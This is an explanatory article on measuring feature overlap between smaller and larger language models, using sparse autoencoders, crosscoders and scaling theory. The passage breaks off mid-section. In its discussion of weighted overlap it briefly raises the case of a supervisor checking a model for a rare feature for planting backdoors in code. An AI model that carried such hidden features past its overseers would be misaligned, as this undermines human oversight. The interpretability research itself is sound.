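# Feature overlap between smaller and larger language models as the capability gap grows

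## What does it mean for a small and a large model to share a feature?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, in a text. Researchers call a property of text that the model represents internally a *feature*, such as being in Arabic or being about tennis. Feature overlap between two models is the extent to which they represent the same features. Large models predict text better than small ones, and one plausible reason is that they represent more features. If so, the share of a large model's features that a given small model also has may shrink as the large model grows. Whether it does depends partly on what counts as the same feature in two different networks, and partly on which total the number of shared features is divided by.

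### Activations, features and superposition

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token's state is a list of numbers called its *activations*. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The space has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M, a small open research model, and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, a larger model from the same family.

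Most work on features starts from the linear representation hypothesis, on which each feature corresponds to a direction in this space. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, illustrate it with the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A model's activations for that headline should reveal that it discusses tennis, that it names Djokovic, that the event took place in England, that the win was decisive, and so on. Write $a_i$ for the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ for how strongly the headline expresses it. The activation vector is then

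$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, a_i$$

where $z_i$ is zero for nearly every feature, since a tennis headline has nothing to do with cats or algebraic geometry. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation and not a law. Some representations curve, or spread over several dimensions, and no single direction captures them.

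The number of features $M$ is probably far larger than the number of dimensions $d$. At most $d$ directions can be mutually perpendicular, so a model that represents more than $d$ features has to use directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This is called *superposition*, and it causes interference. For example, a strong "tennis" signal leaks slightly into the reading for every feature whose direction is not quite perpendicular to the tennis direction. The leakage stays small as long as few features are active at once.

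Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if no more than $k$ features are active on any input, a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough to hold $m$ features and read out each one with a weighted sum. With $k$ fixed, doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of features that fit, so one can infer very little from a model's width about how many features it has. The theorem is about how many features could fit, and superposition in real language models is still a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues note that this can happen even when features do not outnumber neurons.

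### How a sparse autoencoder recovers features

If features do not line up with neurons, we need another way to find their directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that rewrites the language model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a *latent*. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to transformers.

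The SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how active each latent $i$ is on the activation vector $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is the direction along which the encoder looks for the latent, $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ works as a threshold, and ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a latent is either off or positively active. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from whatever is on:

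$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

The vector $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ is the SAE's estimate of the feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i \rVert$$

averaged over a great many tokens. The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between them. Without the second term the SAE could switch on thousands of latents for every token, and there would be no reason for any one of them to correspond to anything in particular.

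Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. One latent in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on mentions of the bridge, and weaker ones are on similar bridges and other tourist sights. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

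The researchers chose the dictionary size of 34 million, so it is not a count of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Each latent is an estimate of a feature, and training the SAE again from another random start can produce different latents.

### Three senses of sharing

Directions in two models can only be compared through something the models share, such as the text they process or the tokens they predict. A direction in Pythia-70M is a list of 512 numbers and a direction in Pythia-410M is a list of 1,024, so the two can't be compared directly. Even two models of equal width have unrelated coordinates if their training starts from different random values.

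Two models share a feature *by activation* if the same inputs switch it on in both. The test is to run both models on the same text, record how active each latent is at every token, and look for pairs of latents, one from each model, whose activations correlate.

A small and a large model share a feature *by effect* if it pushes both models' predictions the same way. A latent's effect can be quite different from what activates it. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that is active mainly on apostrophes. When they removed it from the model's activations, the token whose score dropped most was a following "s", so the latent's effect is to make the model more likely to predict "s" next.

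Two models share a feature *by readout* if a linear probe can recover the property from each model's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, with labels for the property. Looser and stricter definitions of a feature disagree about whether readout is enough to say that a model has the feature. It is enough for Garg and colleagues, who define a feature as a function of the text that exists whether or not any model represents it. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes what the model does.

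Two models can share a feature in one of these senses and not in another, even when they differ only in random seed. Bricken and colleagues trained two such models, both one-layer transformers, on the same data and fitted an SAE to each. The first model has a latent for Arabic script. Its best match in the second model is active on nearly the same tokens, with an activation correlation of 0.91 over about 41 million tokens. But the correlation between the two latents' *logit weights*, the amounts by which each raises or lowers the score of every possible next token, is only 0.23. A more extreme pair, active on abbreviations for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, has an activation correlation of 0.98 and a negative logit-weight correlation.

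For these two models, this is less worrying than it looks. Both PLOS ONE latents strongly promote the full stop that comes next in the citation. They differ in thousands of tiny effects on tokens that were never going to appear, which the researchers attribute to interference from superposition. When they weighted each latent's effect by the tokens that actually came next, similarity of effect closely tracked similarity of activation. However, a one-layer model is an easy test because its features act on the output almost directly. In a deeper model, a feature may work by redirecting attention between positions, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that such a feature need not correspond to any recognisable token in the input or output.

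Readout differs more seriously from the other two, and there is evidence of this across model sizes. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on narrow tasks that require an answer in a set format. It measured AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe could read the target variable with an AUROC of 0.99 or better in every model, but the AUROC of the models' own answers was about 0.71 at 1 billion parameters, 0.97 at 2.8 billion and 0.91 at 12 billion. All six models therefore share the variable by readout, although they differ a good deal in how they use it, and not in order of size.

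Xun also pushed each model's activations along the probe's direction and found no measurable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. This result deserves some caution because, for the two largest models, the measurement noise was bigger than the largest effect seen anywhere in the study. The push might also fail for a geometric reason, even if the model uses the variable. Garg and colleagues show that the best direction for *reading* a feature can differ from the direction along which the model *represents* it. A good probe for "cat" has to be perpendicular to the directions of other features, such as "happy", which can tilt it well away from the direction of "cat" itself.

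Experiments that remove features are more informative. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, into SAE latents. There was only about 12% overlap between the latents the probe weighted most and those to which the model's behaviour was most sensitive. Removing latents from the overlap flipped the model's true-or-false output up to 27% of the time. Removing the same number of latents that only the probe weighted heavily flipped it 6% of the time, compared with 1% for random latents. A small transformer that matches brackets provides a clearer example. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could decode three variables: the nesting depth, a distance, and which open bracket was at the top of the stack. Only the last made any real difference to the model's performance.

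So counting shared features by what probes can read out will tend to give too high a number. That number is not a strict upper limit, because probes can also miss features that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), which studies image models that count objects, reports that altering certain middle-layer activations flipped the predicted count, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations.

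Which sense of sharing a feature matters depends on the use. Someone who wants to monitor a model with probes needs features that a probe can read out from its activations. If a weak model is supplying labels for a stronger one, the feature has to influence the weak model's outputs, because a property that only a probe can find in its activations does not affect the labels.

### Coverage, shared fraction and Jaccard overlap

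Once we have defined sharing and can count the features two models have in common, we still have to choose what to divide that count by, and there are several options. Let $S$ be the set of the smaller model's features and $L$ the set of the larger model's.

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|S \cap L|}{|S|} \qquad \text{shared fraction} = \frac{|S \cap L|}{|L|} \qquad \text{Jaccard overlap} = \frac{|S \cap L|}{|S \cup L|}$$

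*Coverage* is the share of the smaller model's features that the larger model also represents. The *shared fraction* is the share of the larger model's features that the smaller one also represents. *Jaccard overlap* is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both models, so swapping the models doesn't change it.

Take a small model with 10,000 features and compare it with two larger ones. The numbers are invented.

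| | Larger model with 40,000 features | Larger model with 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Features in common | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Coverage | 90% | 98% |
| Shared fraction | 22.5% | 9.8% |
| Jaccard overlap | 22% | 9.8% |

Against the bigger of the two, the small model has more features in common, and coverage rises from 90% to 98%. Over the same step the shared fraction falls by more than half. Somebody who reported only coverage would conclude that models grow more alike as the gap widens, and somebody who reported only the shared fraction would conclude the opposite, from the same data. The link between them is simple:

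$$\text{shared fraction} = \text{coverage} \times \frac{|S|}{|L|}$$

Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the shared fraction cannot exceed the smaller model's feature count divided by the larger model's. If the smaller model has 10,000 features and the larger has 100,000, the shared fraction is at most 10%, even if the larger model has all of the smaller one's features. Jaccard overlap stays close to the shared fraction in both columns because the larger model contains most of the smaller one's features, so the union is only slightly larger than $L$.

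The arithmetic assumes that features match one to one, and in practice they may not. For the same model, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, in a dictionary of 512 latents and three in a dictionary of 4,096. If a large model had three such features where a small one had a single broad one, a researcher might count one match or three. The result can also depend on which model's features one starts with. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) searched one model for the best match to each feature of another, and they note that swapping the models changes the result, so they searched both ways. Each of these measures also counts every feature equally, whether it is active on one token in ten or one in a million.

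### Two growing models, or one

"Do models share more features as they get bigger?" can refer to both models growing together, or to one growing while the other stays the same size.

Feature overlap can rise when both models grow but fall when only one does. Suppose two small models have 10,000 features each and share 7,000, while two large models have 100,000 each and share 90,000. The shared fraction is 70% for the small pair and 90% for the large pair. But a small model and a large one can share at most 10,000 features, which is 10% of the large model's total. If the larger model had a million features, the limit would be 1%. The well-known claim that separately trained models converge on similar representations as they scale is most naturally read as a claim about both models growing, so evidence for it does not by itself show what happens between a small model and a much larger one.

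In the second case, the *capability gap* widens. This gap is the difference between two models in loss (their average prediction error) or in task performance. Parameter count is only a rough stand-in for it, since a well-trained small model can outperform a badly trained large one. Studies of feature overlap often vary something other than capability or size. Wang and colleagues list as open questions whether larger models contain the features of smaller ones and what the larger ones add. Their main experiment compares a Pythia model with a Mamba model, which has a different architecture but is about the same size.

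Comparing a fixed model with a growing one reflects the situation of a supervisor, meaning a weaker model or a person who has to train or check a stronger model. A supervisor who lacks a feature may fail to notice when the stronger model acts on it, and Barez and colleagues point out that models may represent concepts people have no words for. The supervisor may also mislabel training examples that depend on the feature. The stronger model then has to become more accurate than its labels, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization.

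## Why might the shared fraction fall as the larger model grows?

Coverage can't exceed 100%, so if the smaller model stays fixed and the larger one's feature count keeps growing, the shared fraction must eventually fall. The theoretical argument for the fall is therefore mostly an argument that larger models have more features. In the best-known version, the larger model also keeps every feature the smaller one had.

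### Skills learned in order of use

As language models get larger, their average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law in the number of parameters, but individual abilities often appear abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, try to explain both. They suppose that models learn in discrete pieces, called *quanta*. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm, or a basic skill such as continuing a numerical sequence, and a model has either learned it or not. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others. A well-trained network should learn the most useful quanta first, and a larger network should learn the same ones plus more of the less useful ones.

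They also assume that use frequencies follow a power law, so that the $k$-th quantum helps on a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Suppose each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. Write $E$ for a model's *reducible loss*, the part that would vanish if it learned every quantum. A model with the first $n$ quanta then has

$$E(n) \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

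which is a smooth power law, although each quantum arrives in a jump. If every quantum takes up $C$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/C$ of them, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

Michaud and colleagues built a toy dataset to check that this can happen. It has 500 subtasks, some much more frequent than others, and in each the network must determine whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss fell smoothly. The pattern was noisier when the researchers varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, possibly because a network's random starting weights influence which subtasks it learns. If that is right, even two networks of the same size could differ in their rarest skills.

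On most of the real-language tokens that Michaud and colleagues inspected, Pythia models improved at several sizes rather than just one. This could mean that several quanta contribute to the same prediction, but the researchers concede that a gradual process might be the simpler explanation.

Later evidence supports the idea of steps more strongly. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, using models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters. Typically a token's loss stayed flat, dropped over a short interval and flattened again. The timing of these drops was enough to reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell, whether the researchers varied training steps, data or model size.

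Evidence also suggests that different models learn skills in a similar order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned copying first, then simple string operations, and multistep arithmetic late. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. If a small model follows the same order as a large one but stops earlier, its skills will be a subset of the large one's. However, the orders agreed only when "learned" meant reaching a fixed accuracy, not when it was defined relative to each model's own best score.

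All of this evidence concerns tokens and tasks, not features. A skill may need several features and share them with many other skills, so the number of features does not have to grow in proportion to the number of skills.

### The nested-set prediction

Suppose anyway that features behave like quanta. The small model has the $n_S$ most used features and the large model has the $n_L$ most used. The small model's set $S$ then lies entirely inside the large model's set $L$, coverage is 100%, and

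$$\text{shared fraction} = \frac{|S \cap L|}{|L|} = \frac{|S|}{|L|} = \frac{n_S}{n_L}$$

If the number of features is proportional to the number of parameters, the ratio of two models' feature counts equals the ratio of their sizes. The smallest and largest Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues studied have 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, so the smallest would have about 0.3% as many features as the largest.

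We can also put the prediction in terms of loss, which is closer to the capability gap than parameter count is. Since $E \propto n^{-\alpha}$,

$$\frac{n_S}{n_L} = \left(\frac{E_L}{E_S}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $E_S$ and $E_L$ are the two models' reducible losses. Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha \approx 0.083$ for Pythia, which makes the exponent $1/\alpha$ about 12. A larger model whose reducible loss is only 10% lower would have about 3.6 times as many features, for a shared fraction of 28%. At 20% lower, the shared fraction would be about 7%. These figures inherit every assumption of the model and are very sensitive to $\alpha$, so I would not take them as forecasts. They do show how a modest gap in loss could go with a large gap in features.

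Adding parameters does not always add quanta. A model needs enough examples of a skill to learn it, so a larger model trained on the same limited text may learn all the quanta it can from that text before it uses up its capacity. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds this limit to the theory by having parameters and unique data jointly limit the number of quanta. If data is the limit, the shared fraction stops falling even as the larger model grows.

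### Most features, or most of what a model uses?

The shared fraction counts rare and common features alike. *Weighted overlap* instead counts each feature by how often or how strongly it is active. With $w_i$ as the weight of feature $i$,

$$\text{weighted overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S \cap L} w_i}{\sum_{i \in L} w_i}$$

The shared fraction can be much lower than the overlap weighted by importance. In a constructed example, the importance of the $i$-th feature is proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, a small model has the top 10,000 features, and a large one has the top 100,000. The shared fraction is 10%, but the weighted overlap is about 99.5%, because the 90,000 features that the small model lacks account for only half a percent of the total importance. If the large model has the top 1,000,000 features instead, the shared fraction drops to 1%, but the weighted overlap drops only to about 99.3%.

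How reassuring this is depends on the exponent, and 1.5 is generous. Pythia's loss curve implies frequencies proportional to $k^{-1.083}$, a much flatter distribution in which rare quanta matter more. Michaud and colleagues also tried to measure the exponent directly. They grouped 10,000 of the smallest Pythia model's predictions by which parameters each one depended on, treated each group as a quantum, and looked at how group sizes fell off. This gave about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Here is the same example with all three exponents:

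| Exponent | Large model has 100,000 features | Large model has 1,000,000 | Large model has no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| 1.24 | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| 1.083 | 88% | 80% | 56% |
| *Shared fraction* | *10%* | *1%* | *0%* |

Under the flattest distribution, a small model would lack features that account for nearly half of all feature use in a large enough model. Frequency is also a questionable measure of importance for someone checking a model. A feature for planting a backdoor in code would have almost no weight in these sums, even though a supervisor might care about it a lot.

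### How many features fit in a small model?

The quantization model assumes that a small network leaves out rare skills. Work on superposition gives a less clear-cut account of what a network does when it has more features than dimensions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five as a pentagon, with some interference between them. Limited capacity therefore pushes out the least important features first, as nesting requires, but a network may be able to represent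 them all if they are rarely active.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used superposition to develop two competing explanations for why larger models perform better. Their toy network compresses many features, some more frequent than others, into $m$ dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing weight decay, a training setting.

Under weak superposition, a network of width $m$ represents roughly the $m$ most frequent features and ignores the rest. Its loss is the total frequency of the ignored features, as in the quantization model, and larger networks represent more features. Under strong superposition, the network represents all the features, using directions that overlap. The typical squared overlap between two directions is about $1/m$, so a wider network represents the same features with less interference. In that case,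 a small and a large model could share every feature, and the shared fraction would not fall.

Liu, Liu and Gore conclude that real language models are in the strong regime. In four families of open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, they examined the matrix that turns final activations into scores for each possible next token. Squared overlaps between the tokens' directions fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as $m^{-0.91}$, close to the predicted $m^{-1}$.

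This is a serious challenge to the nested-set prediction, but I don't think it is decisive, because the test treats tokens as the features. Small and large models from the same family have essentially the same vocabulary and need a direction for every token in it, so the number of features in this test cannot grow with model size. The test doesn't measure whether larger models represent more abstract properties in their middle layers.

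Even in the strong regime, the toy networks gave only about $m^2/2$ features strong, nearly perpendicular directions, where $m$ is the width. The others got weaker directions with more overlap. If one network is twice as wide as another, and there are more features than either can represent strongly, the wider one represents roughly four times as many strongly. The narrower network would then share about a quarter of the wider one's features if only strongly represented features count, and all of them if weakly represented ones count too.

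Computing features may limit a small model more than storing them does. The theorem of Garg and colleagues shows that even a fairly narrow layer can hold a great many features, but it covers only storing features and reading them out. A model also needs parameters to compute features from the text. A small model could have room for a feature for subtle legal distinctions but lack the parameters to detect when it applies.

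### Do larger models have more features?

Researchers can try to count features with SAEs. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE for each of four open models. For each token, their method picks the layer that most influences the model's prediction, then trains the SAE on activations from those layers. They counted a latent as an interpretable feature if its activation exceeded 15 in at least four contexts.

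| Model | Latents in dictionary | Latents active per token | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7,168 | 32 | 433 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 |

From the smallest model to the largest, parameters grow about 16-fold and the feature count about 32-fold. Zeng and colleagues infer that larger models contain more features for an SAE to find. The direction of the result supports the theory, but the numbers are unreliable. If we take them at face value and assume perfect nesting, the shared fraction would be about 3% for the two Qwen models and 38% for the two Llama models. The parameter ratios would predict about 7% and 13%.

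Several of the researchers' choices affect the counts. The dictionary is always eight times the model's width, so the larger models had more latents to begin with. That can't explain the whole difference, since the dictionary grew less than fivefold. The fixed threshold of 15 may explain some of the rest. Before training, the researchers rescale each activation vector to a length equal to the square root of the model's width, which is about 30 for the smallest model and 64 for the largest. To pass the threshold, a latent's contribution must be half as long as the whole vector in the smallest model, but less than a quarter as long in the largest. The counts also depend on the type of SAE. On Llama-3.2-1B, with the same dictionary size, a standard single-layer SAE yielded 2,916 features, while ScopeSAE yielded 5,319.

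An informal experiment on four eight-layer transformers, 128 to 768 dimensions wide, avoided one of these problems by giving every model an SAE with the same number of latents (24,768). The wider models still stored more features. They also predicted better from any fixed number of features, which fits the idea that they represent the same features with less interference. Both accounts of scaling may therefore be partly right.

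*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) provides less direct evidence. It reports that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of active latents per token is held constant. We would expect this if larger models had more features, but it might also happen if their activations were merely harder to compress.

More fundamentally, dictionary size can determine the result in advance. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows that if features are simple on-or-off directions, the best use of $N$ latents is to capture the $N$ most frequent features. If both models get dictionaries of equal size, and both have more features than that, the two feature counts come out equal. The shared fraction then equals coverage, and no fall due to feature counts can appear.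 If the dictionaries instead grow with the models, as in ScopeSAE, some of the fall comes from the difference in dictionary size. With 7,168 latents against 32,768 and one-to-one matching, the shared fraction cannot exceed 22%, whatever features the models contain.

Latents can also far outnumber features. Some features vary along a curve or surface, as the day of the year might vary around a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering such a shape with more latents. In one simulation by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because nearly all the other latents went to a single common feature. They could not establish whether SAEs on real models behave this way.

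### Replacement and splitting

A larger model might replace some of the smaller one's features, whereas nesting assumes that it keeps them all and adds more. For example, a small model could rely on memorised sums where a larger one learns to add. The larger model would then not need features that recognise particular memorised sums. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scaling might change what networks learn altogether, not just add to it. In the token-level study by Wang, Yang and colleagues, the fitted curves had to allow for losses that rise during training, since models sometimes seem to forget.

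A larger model might also split a smaller model's feature into several. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a small model might have one feature for all text in capital letters, while a large model might have separate ones for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. This would be a difference between the language models themselves, unlike the splitting that a larger SAE dictionary can produce within one model.

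To see how each possibility affects the measures, we can use an example in which the small model has 10,000 features and the large one always has 100,000. We vary what happens to 2,000 of the small model's features.

| What happens to the 2,000 features | Coverage | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|
| The large model keeps them (nesting) | 100% | 10% |
| The large model replaces them | 80% | 8% |
| Each splits into three, and the parts count as new features | 80% | 8% |
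| Each splits into three, and all the parts count as matches | 100% | 14% |

Replacement makes the shared fraction fall further than nesting predicts. Splitting can raise or lower it, depending on whether "Python constant" counts as a match for "capital letters". In the last row, 14,000 of the large model's features have a match among only 10,000 in the small one, so the formula linking coverage to the shared fraction no longer applies. If every feature a larger model added were a finer version of one the small model already had, and all the finer versions counted as matches, the shared fraction would stay at 100% however large the model grew. The shared fraction therefore depends heavily on whether a large model's extra features are new or are refinements, and on whether refinements count as matches.

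Replacing features can lower the weighted overlap far more than the table suggests, because the most used features carry so much of the weight. In the example with exponent 1.5, suppose the large model replaces the ten most used features with others that serve the same function. The weighted overlap falls from 99.5% to about 23%, while the shared fraction stays close to 10%.

Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using probes that could draw on only a few neurons at a time. Some features had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models, some seemed to split into more specific features, and many stayed much the same. We can't tell from these results which features the small models lack, because a feature without its own neuron may still be spread over many neurons. The results do suggest that the most widely useful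 features are fairly stable, since parts of speech, which matter for almost every sentence, looked similar at every size.

Even a stable feature can have less effect in a larger model. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a single neuron that responds to French, the 70-million-parameter model's loss on French text rose by 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, switching off one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

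## How is feature overlap measured, and how far can the measurement be trusted?

Nobody can list a model's features directly, so every published figure for feature overlap measures overlap between latents. Researchers either train a separate SAE on each model and then look for matching latents, or train a single dictionary on both models and check which latents each model uses. Both methods produce sizeable errors. Some vary with model size or dictionary size, so they could create a false drop in the shared fraction or hide a real one.

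### Matching latents by their activations

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, give a typical procedure for two separately trained SAEs. Running both models on the same text, they compute a correlation for each latent $i$ of model A and each latent $j$ of model B:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t \left(f_i(t) - \bar f_i\right)\left(g_j(t) - \bar g_j\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \left(f_i(t) - \bar f_i\right)^2 \, \sum_t \left(g_j(t) - \bar g_j\right)^2}}$$

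where $f_i(t)$ and $g_j(t)$ are the two latents' activations at token $t$, and the bars mark averages over the whole text. A correlation of 1 means that the two latents rise and fall together. Each latent of A gets as its partner whichever latent of B correlates with it most.

This method matches every latent with another, even when the match is poor, so the pairs need filtering. Lan and colleagues drop pairs whose strongest activations fall on punctuation, line breaks or padding, pairs whose top five tokens have no keyword in common, and pairs with a correlation below 0.1. Because the method compares activations token by token, it works only if both models split text into the same tokens, which usually means they come from the same family.

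In *many-to-one* pairing, several latents of A can share a partner in B. Under a *one-to-one* rule, each latent of B can have only one partner. Lan and colleagues report most of their results after removing the many-to-one pairs. The choice of rule determines how split features are counted. If a small model's SAE has one latent for all the days of the week and a large model's SAE has one for each day, a many-to-one rule could match all seven day latents to the single one, but a one-to-one rule can match only one of them.

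The correlation cut-off determines whether the seven day latents count as matches. If each latent is either on or off and the seven days are equally common, the correlation between the "Monday" latent and the general day-of-the-week latent is about $\sqrt{1/7}$, or 0.38. For a latent that splits evenly in two, it is about $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71. A cut-off of 0.7 would therefore accept a two-way split and reject a seven-way one, although both refine a feature that the small model has.

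The amount of text limits which features the method can measure. Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens for their Pythia models and 22,500 for Google's Gemma models. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens will probably not appear in such a small sample, and rare features are the ones that a small model is supposed to lack. Bricken and colleagues used 41 million tokens, which is much better for finding rare features.

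The quality of the SAEs can affect measured overlap more than the language models themselves do. With publicly available SAEs, Lan and colleagues kept roughly 20–30% of feature pairs after filtering. They kept only 2–4% when they trained their own SAEs on Pythia models with 100 million tokens; some of the public SAEs had been trained on about 8 billion. They attributed the drop to their SAEs, which had probably captured the models' features less well. From the lower figures alone, a researcher might conclude that the models had almost nothing in common.

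### One dictionary for two models

A *crosscoder* avoids the matching step. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as an SAE that reads from and writes to several layers or several models at once. For two models, the encoder combines both models' activations on the same text into one set of latent activations $f_i(x)$. Each model then has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the common set. Training minimises

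$$\sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \left( \lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert \right)$$

where $x^m$ is model $m$'s activation vector, $\hat{x}^m$ is its reconstruction, and $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the directions that latent $i$ writes to in the two models. This is the ordinary SAE loss with the two models' terms added together.

Since the two models have the same latent activations, only the decoder vectors can show whether a latent belongs to one model or both. The usual test is the *relative decoder norm*:

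$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A \rVert}{\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert}$$

A latent with a value near 0.5 writes about equally strongly to both models, so researchers count it as shared. A latent with a value near 1 writes almost only to A, and one with a value near 0 writes almost only to B, so researchers count each as exclusive to the model it writes to.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The relative norms fell into three clear clusters, with four to five thousand latents exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. This much sharing is unsurprising because one model is a modified copy of the other. But for a few thousand of the shared latents, the two models' decoder directions were barely or negatively correlated. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned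 model uses these old concepts in a new way. If so, the two models share these features' activations but perhaps not their effects.

Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, and grouped the layers by the latents they shared. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a third group, and those of the two larger models formed a fourth. They infer that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow. This fits the idea that larger models have extra features, but the analysis was preliminary and they did not count the extra features.

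### Errors in the exclusivity test

Crosscoders are biased towards shared latents. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, attributes this bias to the loss. Suppose that representing a feature reduces one model's reconstruction error by $g$ and adds $c$ to the sparsity penalty. A latent for a feature that only one model has then improves the loss by $g - c$, while a latent for a feature that both models have improves it by twice as much. When there are too few latents for all the features, training therefore tends to use them for shared features first.

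An exclusive latent can compensate for this difference by being active more often. In comparisons of real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many were active in seemingly unrelated contexts. They reproduced the pattern in a simulation with known features. Exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones when there were only 1,024 latents for 700 features, but about equally often when there were 4,096 latents for 450 features.

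This bias would inflate the shared fraction in a comparison between a small and a large model. Capturing rare features that only the large model has reduces the loss least, so those features are the least likely to get a latent. The researchers think latents are always scarce for real models, because even their largest SAEs fall far short of capturing everything a model represents.

The relative decoder norm can also err in the opposite direction, making shared features look exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways this happens. If a feature is weaker in one model, the sparsity penalty can shrink its decoder vector there to zero, although the feature is still present. Alternatively, the crosscoder can represent one shared feature with two latents, each writing to only one model. The penalty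 adds the two models' decoder norms separately, so it is no larger for two such latents than for a single shared one.

To check for these errors, Minder and colleagues take a latent that appears exclusive to the chat model and ask how well it would explain the base model's activations if it were allowed to write there. They find the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits each model:

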